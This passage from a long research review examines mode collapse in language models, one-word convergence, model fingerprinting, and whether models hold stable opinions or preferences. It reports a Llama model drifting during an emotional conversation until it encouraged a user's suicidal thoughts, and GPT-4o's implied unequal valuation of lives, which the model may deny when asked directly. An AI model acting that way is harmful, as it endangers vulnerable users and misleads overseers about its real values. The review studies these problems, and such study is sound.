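| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, same model, min-p sampling (Jiang and colleagues) | Not given | 61% |

A threshold of 0.8 therefore often counts two different ideas as convergence. The averages between models also look less striking, since the lowest, 0.71, is about what different ideas would produce. But some convergence remains under the stricter baseline, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. This ratio is rough because the 61 percent describes answers by a single model, while the different ideas came from a pool of 43 models.

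The stricter baseline may also be too strict. It consists entirely of model answers, so if all models share a style that makes different ideas sound alike, the baseline includes that style and hides part of the convergence. Human answers to the same requests would solve this. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

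### Rivers, thieves and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked whether the time metaphors form two clusters. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 50 metaphors each, then had Claude Fable 5 record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, sculptors in 18 percent, pickpockets in 16 percent and weavers in 14 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, including glaciers, candles and calligraphers.

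The original data had no second cluster either. Rivers appeared in 90 percent of the 2,150 answers from the 43 models, and weaving in only 3 percent. The chart probably showed two clusters because it reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation.

This correction strengthens the case for mode collapse, because one image with 90 percent of the answers shows less variety than two clusters would have. The long tail comes largely from five of the 15 models, which often replied with a list of metaphors. Of the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 percent used the river.

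However, time was a favourable example for finding similar answers. Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen in advance, including love, food and the Internet, a model's answers were on average most alike about time. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus.

If models sometimes produce the rarer images without special instructions, a better prompt might bring out more of them, as Verbalized Sampling did for poems and jokes. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings. In one of the most effective, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in, rose from 17 to 29 within a single model and from 44 to 120 across all 15 models.

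The ideas changed less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that Claude could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the share of answers that Claude could not classify roughly doubled. The study did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

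Even so, the result undermines the inference that only training can help. One sampling method, min-p, had failed to increase variety, but that is little evidence that other methods would fail too. An earlier reanalysis by Schaeffer had already found no good evidence that min-p increases variety.

### The One-Word Census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to answer each of 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree." and "Name a cheese.", eight times, using only one word. A program can compare such short answers exactly, so the study doesn't use embeddings. An earlier version had 44 models and 31 of the prompts.

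The models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time when asked to "pick a word". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the second most common one. Tesla made up 95 percent of the inventors other than Edison, and mustard made up 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup. Asking for "an unusual fruit" raised the number of different fruits that 44 models named from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan together made up 78 percent of the answers.

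Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given the other models' answers. The score, called surprisal, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the share of the other models' answers that match. An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it and 2 bits if a quarter do. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, at 1.00 bits. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least conventional, at 5.30 bits, which corresponds to answers that typically match about 2.5 percent of the other models' answers.

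In general, the heavily post-trained assistants from the largest companies were the most conventional, and lightly trained or role-playing models the least. In three open training pipelines, the largest step towards the shared answers came with SFT. The pattern across generations depends on the developer, as these examples show:

| Developer | Surprisal in bits, roughly from older to newer models |
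|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 2.06, GPT-4o 1.63, GPT-5 1.47, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.94, GPT-6.1 Sol 1.24 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.11, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.34, Gemini 3.8 Flash 1.20 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku 2.29, Opus 4.5 1.00, Opus 5 1.67, Opus 5.5 1.35, Sonnet 5.5 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324 1.61, V3.2 3.23, V4 Pro 1.81 |

OpenAI's GPT models, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional across releases, while several recent Claude models became less so. These sequences mix small and large models, though. Comparing only models of the same tier, Parikh found no clear trend across the six largest developers as a group.

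The DeepSeek scores are more informative about causes. According to the company's documentation, V3.2 descends from the same base model as V3-0324 and had no separate pretraining run. Its score is still twice as high, so the difference must come from training after the base model. Developers can therefore change convergence at this level, whether or not DeepSeek intended to.

A high score can mean that a model has unusual favourites or that it chooses widely. Claude Fable 5 named Gouda as its cheese eight times out of eight, which is an unusual favourite. WizardLM-2, by contrast, scored 3.04 bits at the normal temperature but only 0.94 when Parikh requested a temperature of zero, so its favourites were much the same as everyone else's. In the terms used so far, the first model has some distinctness and the second has mostly range. (The check was impossible for 47 of the 105 models, because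 the services that ran them ignored the requested temperature.)

Reasoning before answering also made models more conventional. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 as normally served. Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing one model's reasoning hardly changed the variety of its answers. The two results are compatible, since a model's answers can vary just as much while being closer to other models' answers.

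### People as the baseline

Unlike the metaphor studies, the census has a human baseline, at least for single words. Around 2004, psychologists had asked American undergraduates to list members of categories such as trees and fruits. Parikh compared the first item on each student's list with the models' answers in 20 shared categories.

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers, compared with 36 percent of the students'. Oak was the first tree listed by 31 percent of students and in 95 percent of model answers. Fourteen percent of students began their list of fruits with orange, which appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

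Each model answered eight times and each student only once, so Parikh also gave every model a single vote for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' votes were as spread out as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for the students. At least one student had also given the model's answer in 92 percent of the models' choices.

In these figures, the models give the modal answer far more consistently than people do. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that released models reproduce a human mixture by default, because a faithful mixture would name an oak about a third of the time. The models are not producing a mean either, since tree names cannot be averaged.

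One exception was a question asking for a country, which students answered from where they lived and models couldn't, because they don't live anywhere. Of the students, 66 percent named their own country, the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers, and their other answers were spread across countries such as Japan, France and Canada.

The students wrote long lists while the models gave one word, so this is not a matched experiment. The students were also a narrow group, but a broader group would probably have given more varied answers and widened the gap. A greater limitation is that naming a tree takes no skill or thought. The result makes it more plausible that models are also narrower than people when they write metaphors or essays, but confirming this would require comparing their writing with human metaphors and essays.

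### Identifying a model from one answer

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence. The researchers collected 11,000 answers from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

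To find out which clues mattered, they altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| What the classifier received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The original answer | 97.1% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
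| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Vocabulary alone is nearly enough to identify which model wrote an answer, since shuffling the words destroys the argument but preserves most of the accuracy. The most distinctive phrases were ordinary ones, including "certainly" and "such as" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. For these five models and a group of open assistants, just the first token of an answer gave an accuracy of around 50 percent.

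But vocabulary can't be the only clue, because accuracy stays above 90 percent after the text is translated into Chinese. Later papers disagree about how to interpret this. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), which looks for similar fingerprints in models that also handle images, takes the persistence of the fingerprints as a sign that they go beyond "surface token statistics". Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, conclude from the same study that most of the signal comes from surface style.

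The data do not quite support either reading. Translating or paraphrasing an answer preserves its length, level of detail and order of points, which are matters of neither vocabulary nor opinion. Summarising removes most of these, and accuracy falls sharply, though it remains almost three times as high as guessing. The remaining accuracy could come from differences in what the models mentioned or in how thorough they were. When Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT describe the differences, it called its own answers detailed and Claude's concise, and a summary of a detailed answer will probably still contain more than a summary of a concise one.

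Parikh cites a 2026 paper by Tomas Bruckner on fingerprinting models from the distribution of their one-token outputs, which requires even less text from each answer than earlier work. Two models can have the same most common output and still differ in how often they produce it and in what their other outputs are.

### How models can be alike and still recognisable

A classifier's accuracy in telling two models apart shows that they differ in some consistent way, but not that the difference is large or interesting. Suppose two models both describe time as a river in 90 percent of their answers and as a thief in the rest, but the first opens with "Certainly!" in 95 percent of its answers and the second in 5 percent. A classifier that uses only the opening will identify the right model 95 percent of the time, while one that uses only the metaphor can do no better than guessing.

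For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. They read this as convergence, since completely separate models would have given 1. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the count would be about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. A count of 8 therefore means that the models overlap, but that each model's answers are still more like one another than like those of other models.

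Sun and colleagues found the same thing with a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1. Two answers by the same model scored 0.66 on average, and two answers by different models scored 0.50.

Training data can explain part of why models resemble each other and part of why they differ. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, from Meta and Google, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two models apart only 59.8 percent of the time, down from 96.5 percent before the fine-tuning, where guessing would score 50 percent. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on answers from Meta's assistant and the other on answers from Google's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time.

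A model can pick up another model's manner from its answers. If several companies train on text by the same popular chatbot, their models will sound alike, though differences in their data will keep them recognisable. Jiang and colleagues list such contamination as a possible cause of the convergence, but outsiders cannot check this for models whose training data are secret. Another of Sun's tests may reflect the same effect. When the classifier was trained without Grok and had to assign Grok's answers to one of the remaining models, it attributed 82.8 percent of them to ChatGPT.

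Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 such answers and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less well for answers that people rated about equally and for answers that people disagreed about. The researchers argue that a reward model may therefore favour one of several equally good answers. They may be right, but part of the drop would occur even with a good judge, because correlations usually weaken when the items' true scores are close together.

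A classifier could also tell four base models apart by their writing, identifying the right one 87.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. Two perfect predictors of the same text would write indistinguishably, so these models must have learned from different text or learned it imperfectly in different ways, neither of which requires a model to have a point of view.

### Whether a fingerprint is a perspective

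A fingerprint would count as a perspective only if it appeared in a model's judgements of particular things as well as in its phrasing. Phrasing alone can identify a writer without revealing their opinions, as when people recognise a colleague's emails by the sign-off.

Kriegmair and Wulff tested for this by removing the prose. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how pleasant, how exciting and how moral each word is. The models could reply only with a number, which left no room for "certainly" or bullet points. Each model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of about 75 million ratings. The researchers then split each rating into parts:

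rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

Suppose one model rates "thunder" 7 for excitement and "library" 3. A second model rates them 8 and 4. It differs from the first only in that both ratings are one point higher, which is a response bias and belongs to the "model" part. A third model rates "thunder" 4 and "library" 6. Its average is the same as the first model's, but it rates "library" above "thunder", and this difference belongs to the "model × word" part. Repeating each rating separates such differences from noise.

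On average, the "model × word" part accounted for 16.9 percent of the variation, and agreement about the words accounted for 32.1 percent. As a null baseline, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings by models with no individual judgements, and the "model × word" part then accounted for less than 0.033 percent. The models' deviations also formed a pattern, in that a model's unusual ratings on one scale were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own unusual ratings on the other scales as from those of other models.

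This is better evidence of individuality than any classifier's accuracy, but it still does not measure an outlook. Individual judgement explained the least variation for pleasantness (4.8 percent) and the most for whether a word seems masculine or feminine (34 percent). On morality, the models differed substantially in how high they rated words overall, which is a response bias. Some of the predictability may also come from overlapping scales, since five concern the senses and two concern the age at which people learn a word.

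The larger limitation is that the five ratings were repeated samples from the same prompt. If a model reacts oddly to a particular combination of instructions and word, it will do so all five times, and the oddity will look like individuality in the analysis. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the patterns persist when a word appears in context and whether they predict a model's other behavior.

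Small changes in wording can greatly change models' answers. In Parikh's census, diamond made up 30 percent of the answers to "Name a gemstone." When he asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead, its share was 88 percent. Few people would say that their favourite gemstone depends on which phrase they hear. Fable 5 answered "Name a cheese." with Gouda all eight times, but this doesn't show that it would still choose Gouda if asked what to put in a sandwich.

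## Tests of whether a model holds stable opinions, and whose they resemble

A model's answer to a question about rent control or the death penalty shows a stable opinion only if the model takes the same position when the wording, the format and the user's mood change. Most researchers who look for opinions in models borrow questionnaires from the social sciences, and they have reached conflicting conclusions. One team found that models' values become more coherent as the models get larger. Another found that trivial changes to a questionnaire often shifted models' answers by more than the usual difference between countries' answers.

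### What one survey leaves open

Suppose a model answers "A" whenever researchers ask whether cities should control rents, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. It may favour rent control, or it may favour the letter A. If the researchers swap the options and the model still answers "A", the letter explains the answer. Other checks rule out other explanations:

- Rewording the question shows whether the answer depends on a particular phrase, as it did when Parikh replaced "gemstone" with "precious stone".
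- A free answer shows whether the model would express the view when nobody supplies a list of options. The two formats gave very different results for Dierking and colleagues' one-sided models.
- Another language shows whether the position comes only with English text.
- Pushback shows whether the model gives up the position to please the user.
- A cost shows whether the position affects what the model does, for example when acting on it means turning down a request.

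A single multiple-choice survey includes none of these checks. It also can't distinguish a weakly held view from an imitation of a divided public. If a model is asked whether it supports rent control and the output is "yes" in 60 percent of samples, it may lean slightly towards rent control, or it may be reproducing the answers of a population in which 60 percent of people favour it, as a good base model would.

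### Closer to liberals, but not very close

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the best-known early survey, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. These models are long obsolete, but the results still shape the debate. For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to each answer letter with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

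Their score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one set of answers into the other. If everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" is all three steps away and scores 0.

These are the scores for an older base model and a later tuned one, which differ in more than their tuning:

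| Political group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model resembled liberals more than any other political group, and OpenAI's other tuned models also tended to resemble educated, wealthier people. But the tuned model was further than the base model from every group in the table, including liberals, though it had moved away from liberals the least.

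The likely reason is that the tuned model typically assigned more than 99 percent of the probability to one option, whereas real liberals disagree with one another. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with an exaggerated version of each group, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer, it matched liberals and moderates well. For example, it assigned a probability above 99 percent to approving of Joe Biden. The model's answers thus resemble the mode of particular groups, which is evidence against a literal mean of the public.

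The score alone would be poor evidence of whether a model takes one side or settles in the middle. Suppose half the public chooses option 1 and half chooses option 4. A model that always chooses 1 scores 0.5, and so does a model that always chooses 2. The concentration of probability on popular answers can distinguish the two.

The researchers also told models to answer as members of particular groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's views, but the gaps between well-represented and poorly represented groups remained, which shows a limit on the range of perspectives the models can adopt. Tuned models declined to answer only 1 or 2 percent of the questions, even though developers encourage them to avoid taking sides. The neutrality that Lambert complains about may show up much less when models can reply only by choosing a letter.

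To see whether a model sided with the same people on every topic, Santurkar and colleagues calculated the share of topics on which its closest group was also its closest group overall. The average across traits such as religion and income was 0.575 for text-davinci-003, which sided with conservatives on religion. The highest score, 0.622, belonged to the base model ada. A base model can resemble the same part of the public on many topics simply because those people wrote much of its training text, so this kind of consistency is not commitment. (A person with firm views may also agree with liberals about guns and conservatives about religion.)

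A later result looks more like an average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared the cultural profiles that models produced for different countries with the countries' real ones. The models' profiles were close together, near the middle of the scale on nearly all of six dimensions, so the models evidently understated how much countries differ.

Whether the models also held middling views is less clear. If a model chooses 1 on a five-point scale under one format and 5 under another, its average is 3, although it never chose 3. To distinguish this from a model that consistently chooses 3, researchers have to check how much each answer changes between formats.

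### Ranking five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences are coherent, not whose preferences they resemble. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a national carbon tax, an asteroid strike or receiving a kayak, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models could reply only "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and presented each pair in both orders.

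They then fitted a statistical model that works much like the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², and predicts that a language model will choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the predicted probability is 84 percent. The better one set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the preferences are.

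Larger and more capable models did better on this test. They also gave contradictory preferences less often, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of sets of three options, and the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent.

This is good evidence that the answers are not random, but the choice of outcomes makes coherence easier. Almost anybody would rank a fall in global poverty above an asteroid strike, so a model can do the same without an individual outlook. Consistent rankings of outcomes on which sensible people disagree would be stronger evidence of one.

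The study included several of the checks that a single survey leaves out. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings of the question, typing errors and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B". It also included open questions about imaginary choices that had no consequences for the model, such as which painting it would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, so the rankings carry over to free answers, but with many exceptions.

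Models also became more alike as they became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data are responsible. On 150 proposals for US policy, most models clustered on the political left. That is away from the middle, as the survival claim predicts, but models from different companies share this position, so it does little to distinguish them. The researchers used a Llama model to simulate the politicians in the comparison, so the models' exact positions on the political map are doubtful.

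### Always choosing A

Some models answered "A" in both orders when the outcomes were close in value. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference in a format that has no option for it. In their example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was $1,000, it chose the car.

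That pattern is consistent with a model that has a real trade-off between money and cars and defaults to one letter when the two options have nearly equal utility. The researchers' broader evidence is weaker. They show that averaging over both orders of the options makes the fitted utilities more accurate, but averaging would help with any habit of favouring one letter, whether or not indifference causes it.

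Their most widely quoted result depends on close comparisons of this kind. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that the model may deny such a preference when someone asks directly. The calculation fits a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, a trade of ten lives for one requires a gap between their b values of a ln 10, or 2.3a. Suppose a is 0.1. The gap is then only 0.23, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. A modest difference in how a model answers hypothetical questions can therefore turn into a shocking exchange rate.

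### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated a version of this test with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again appeared to favour some countries' lives over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" every time, for every pairing among 11 countries.

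The researchers conclude that the forced choice produced the ranking of lives. This is a serious objection to the exchange rates, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o treats the countries equally. A model trained to stay neutral about nationality would also choose "no preference" when allowed to, even if it still favoured some countries in other decisions. That choice is evidence of the model's stated values, which may differ from its behaviour.

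The rest of the study measured how much answers change when the question format changes. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation of answers between 15 countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

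This is a demanding comparison, because national averages hide most of the disagreement within each country. The researchers also didn't give people both formats, although people's survey answers depend on format too. The experiment shows that models' answers are too unstable to support fine comparisons between cultures, but not that models are less stable than people.

In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The researchers then changed how they asked for the judgement. A larger number means that the change had a larger effect, although the columns use two slightly different formulas:

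| Cultural dimension | Comparing letters or rating each separately | Number of points on the scale | Role given to the model | Explaining before rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term thinking | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.367 | 0.770 |
| Indulgence | 0.168 | 0.088 | 0.064 | 0.487 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.338 | 0.298 |
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.293 | 0.178 |
| Competitiveness | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283 |
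| Acceptance of hierarchy | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.015 |

Khan and colleagues say that none of the four changes should affect a stable preference. That is fair for the number of points on the scale, where the effects were smallest, but less fair for the two changes with the largest effects. A hiring manager and a career coach may reasonably want different things from a cover letter, and a judge who has to give reasons may notice something missed in a quick rating. A model whose opinion changes once it has explained itself still lacks commitment in the strict sense, but the change may come from better thinking rather than sensitivity to format. Several of the effects, including 0.298 for avoidance of uncertainty, could also be due to chance.

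The study also found that models represented particular countries poorly. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were about six times as far from real countries' answers as those countries' answers were from one another. Using software to optimise the prompt with example answers reduced the ratio to about two. The researchers describe the models' answers as erratic, which doesn't fit a simple picture of models converging on a common centre.

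### How both results can hold

Mazeika and colleagues mostly report correlations between rankings, while Khan and colleagues report how far answers move. Suppose a model rates four policies 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and a new format changes the ratings to 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect because the order and spacing are the same, but every answer has moved by a quarter of the scale. The model would therefore appear stable if judged by the correlation but unstable if judged by the size of the shift.

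A high correlation can also hide frequent reversals between close options. If the true utilities of many outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and each format adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, rankings from two formats will have a correlation of about 0.92. But if two outcomes have true utilities only 0.2 apart, a single format will put them in the wrong order about 32 percent of the time. Changing the format would therefore rarely reverse a model's preference for a kayak over an asteroid strike, but it could often reverse a preference between two similar tax policies.

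Both sets of results are therefore compatible with a model that has a stable broad ranking but answers close questions unreliably. Averaging over orders and repeated samples brings out the broad ranking, so it is a sensible way to study a model's general tendencies. But a user who asks once gets a single answer in a single format, and is still exposed to the instability that averaging removes.

### Choices between conflicting principles

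A questionnaire with fixed options may miss differences that appear when a model has to act. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that set two worthwhile values against each other. (The lead author is not the Zhang of *Verbalized Sampling*.) In one request, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. A model can respect the user's creative wishes or object to glamorizing shoplifting, but it can hardly do both fully.

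The models were five versions of Claude, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers then scored every model's reply on that scale. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000.

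These differences often corresponded to the company that made the model. On the requests that divided the models most, Claude models expressed "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity" more often, OpenAI's models favoured efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok showed more emotional depth. Individual replies could also differ considerably in substance. When a grieving user asked for a letter in the voice of their dead father, three Claude models declined to write as him, while most of the other models complied. When another user demanded to know whom to vote for, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris.

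This is better evidence of distinctness than a classifier that recognises words such as "certainly", because the models differed in what they were willing to do. It seems to conflict with the growing similarity that Mazeika and colleagues found, but much of the conflict probably comes from the different questions the studies asked. Models can agree that less poverty is good and still disagree about whether to write a letter from a dead parent. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the models' value profiles only from requests on which the models had disagreed, so the profiles exaggerate how much the models differ in ordinary use.

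The evidence that models hold stable opinions is weaker. The disagreement score uses one reply from each model to each request, so it can't distinguish a consistent difference between two models from random variation in each model's replies. If each model complied with the shoplifting request half the time at random, two models would disagree in half of all cases without either having a position. The company-wide patterns are more reliable, since random variation would tend to cancel out over thousands of requests. But a Claude model identified the values, using categories that came from conversations with Claude, and human judges might have classified them differently.

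Models that follow the same written rules also disagreed. After removing similar requests, the researchers still had 26,295 that strongly divided OpenAI's five models, all of which the company trains to follow its Model Spec. Among requests with high disagreement, all five models broke the Spec 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent among requests with low disagreement. (Three models judged the violations, and they agreed with one another only moderately.)

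Zhang and colleagues trace many of these cases to rules that conflict or allow several readings. Under the Spec, for example, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid enabling harm. A written description of a model's character can therefore determine its behaviour where the description is clear. Other parts of training determine the rest, and may well give the model habits of judgement that nobody wrote down.

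### How a conversation changes the character

All these tests use isolated questions. People have longer conversations with models, and a model that answers a questionnaire consistently may behave differently after twenty messages from someone in distress.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from editor to leviathan, and answer the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. The direction with the largest differences had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and consultants, analysts and reviewers at the other.

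On the main direction, the default Assistant was only 3 percent of the full range from the professional end. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle. A blend of all 275 characters would have been far from either end of the main direction, so the Assistant is not an average of them. But many of the characters are fantastical creatures, such as a leviathan, and any ordinary office worker might also look extreme in comparison. The roles closest to the Assistant include generalist, interpreter and synthesizer, which rarely call for an opinion of one's own, so the Assistant could be distinct from other characters and still have little commitment to any view.

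The researchers then tracked the models' positions on this axis during conversations. Coding and practical questions kept the models close to the Assistant. The models drifted away when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged the user's thoughts of suicide. The researchers reduced such failures by keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range on the axis, a method they call activation capping.

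Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character. Anthropic, where several of them work, also admits that "even those of us shaping it don't fully know" who the Assistant is. The paper's evidence comes from three open models, none made by Anthropic, so other assistants may drift more or less. A model may also drift without giving up an opinion, just as a person can speak more gently to a grieving friend without changing their politics, although a model that encourages suicide has clearly changed more than its tone.

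This result makes one of the checks in *Utility Engineering* less reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues placed their preference questions inside long software-engineering logs and found that the utilities hardly changed, but Lu and colleagues found the least drift in contexts like coding. Asking the same questions after an emotional conversation would be a harder test. So would having a user argue against a model's stated opinion for several turns, which none of these experiments tried.

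### Whether assistants are becoming more coherent

*Utility Engineering* is the main evidence that models' preferences are becoming more coherent, but it reports that trend across different models, ordered by their scores on a general knowledge test. It doesn't follow one company's assistant from release to release, so it can't show how heavier post-training affects the Assistant's character.

This training may make the character less coherent. Developers want the Assistant to be truthful, cheerful, inoffensive and cautious, and to help with almost anything. Each new demand can conflict with the others, and the contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec show that some already do. Under Anthropic's persona selection model, post-training selects a character who fits all the training examples. If no plausible person would produce all of those examples, they may not pick out a stable character.

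Conflicting demands can still produce a coherent character. People have to be both honest and kind, and they develop fairly predictable ways of choosing when the two conflict. The consistent differences between companies' models suggest that assistants do something similar, at least on average. But it is hard to tell how predictable any single assistant is without repeated samples from each model.

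None of the models in these studies came out in 2026. Newer assistants may hold steadier opinions, since developers have had time to work on drift, or they may only have become better at giving the same answer to familiar survey questions. Repeating the old questionnaires would not show which is true, because the questions and many published answers could now be in the training data.
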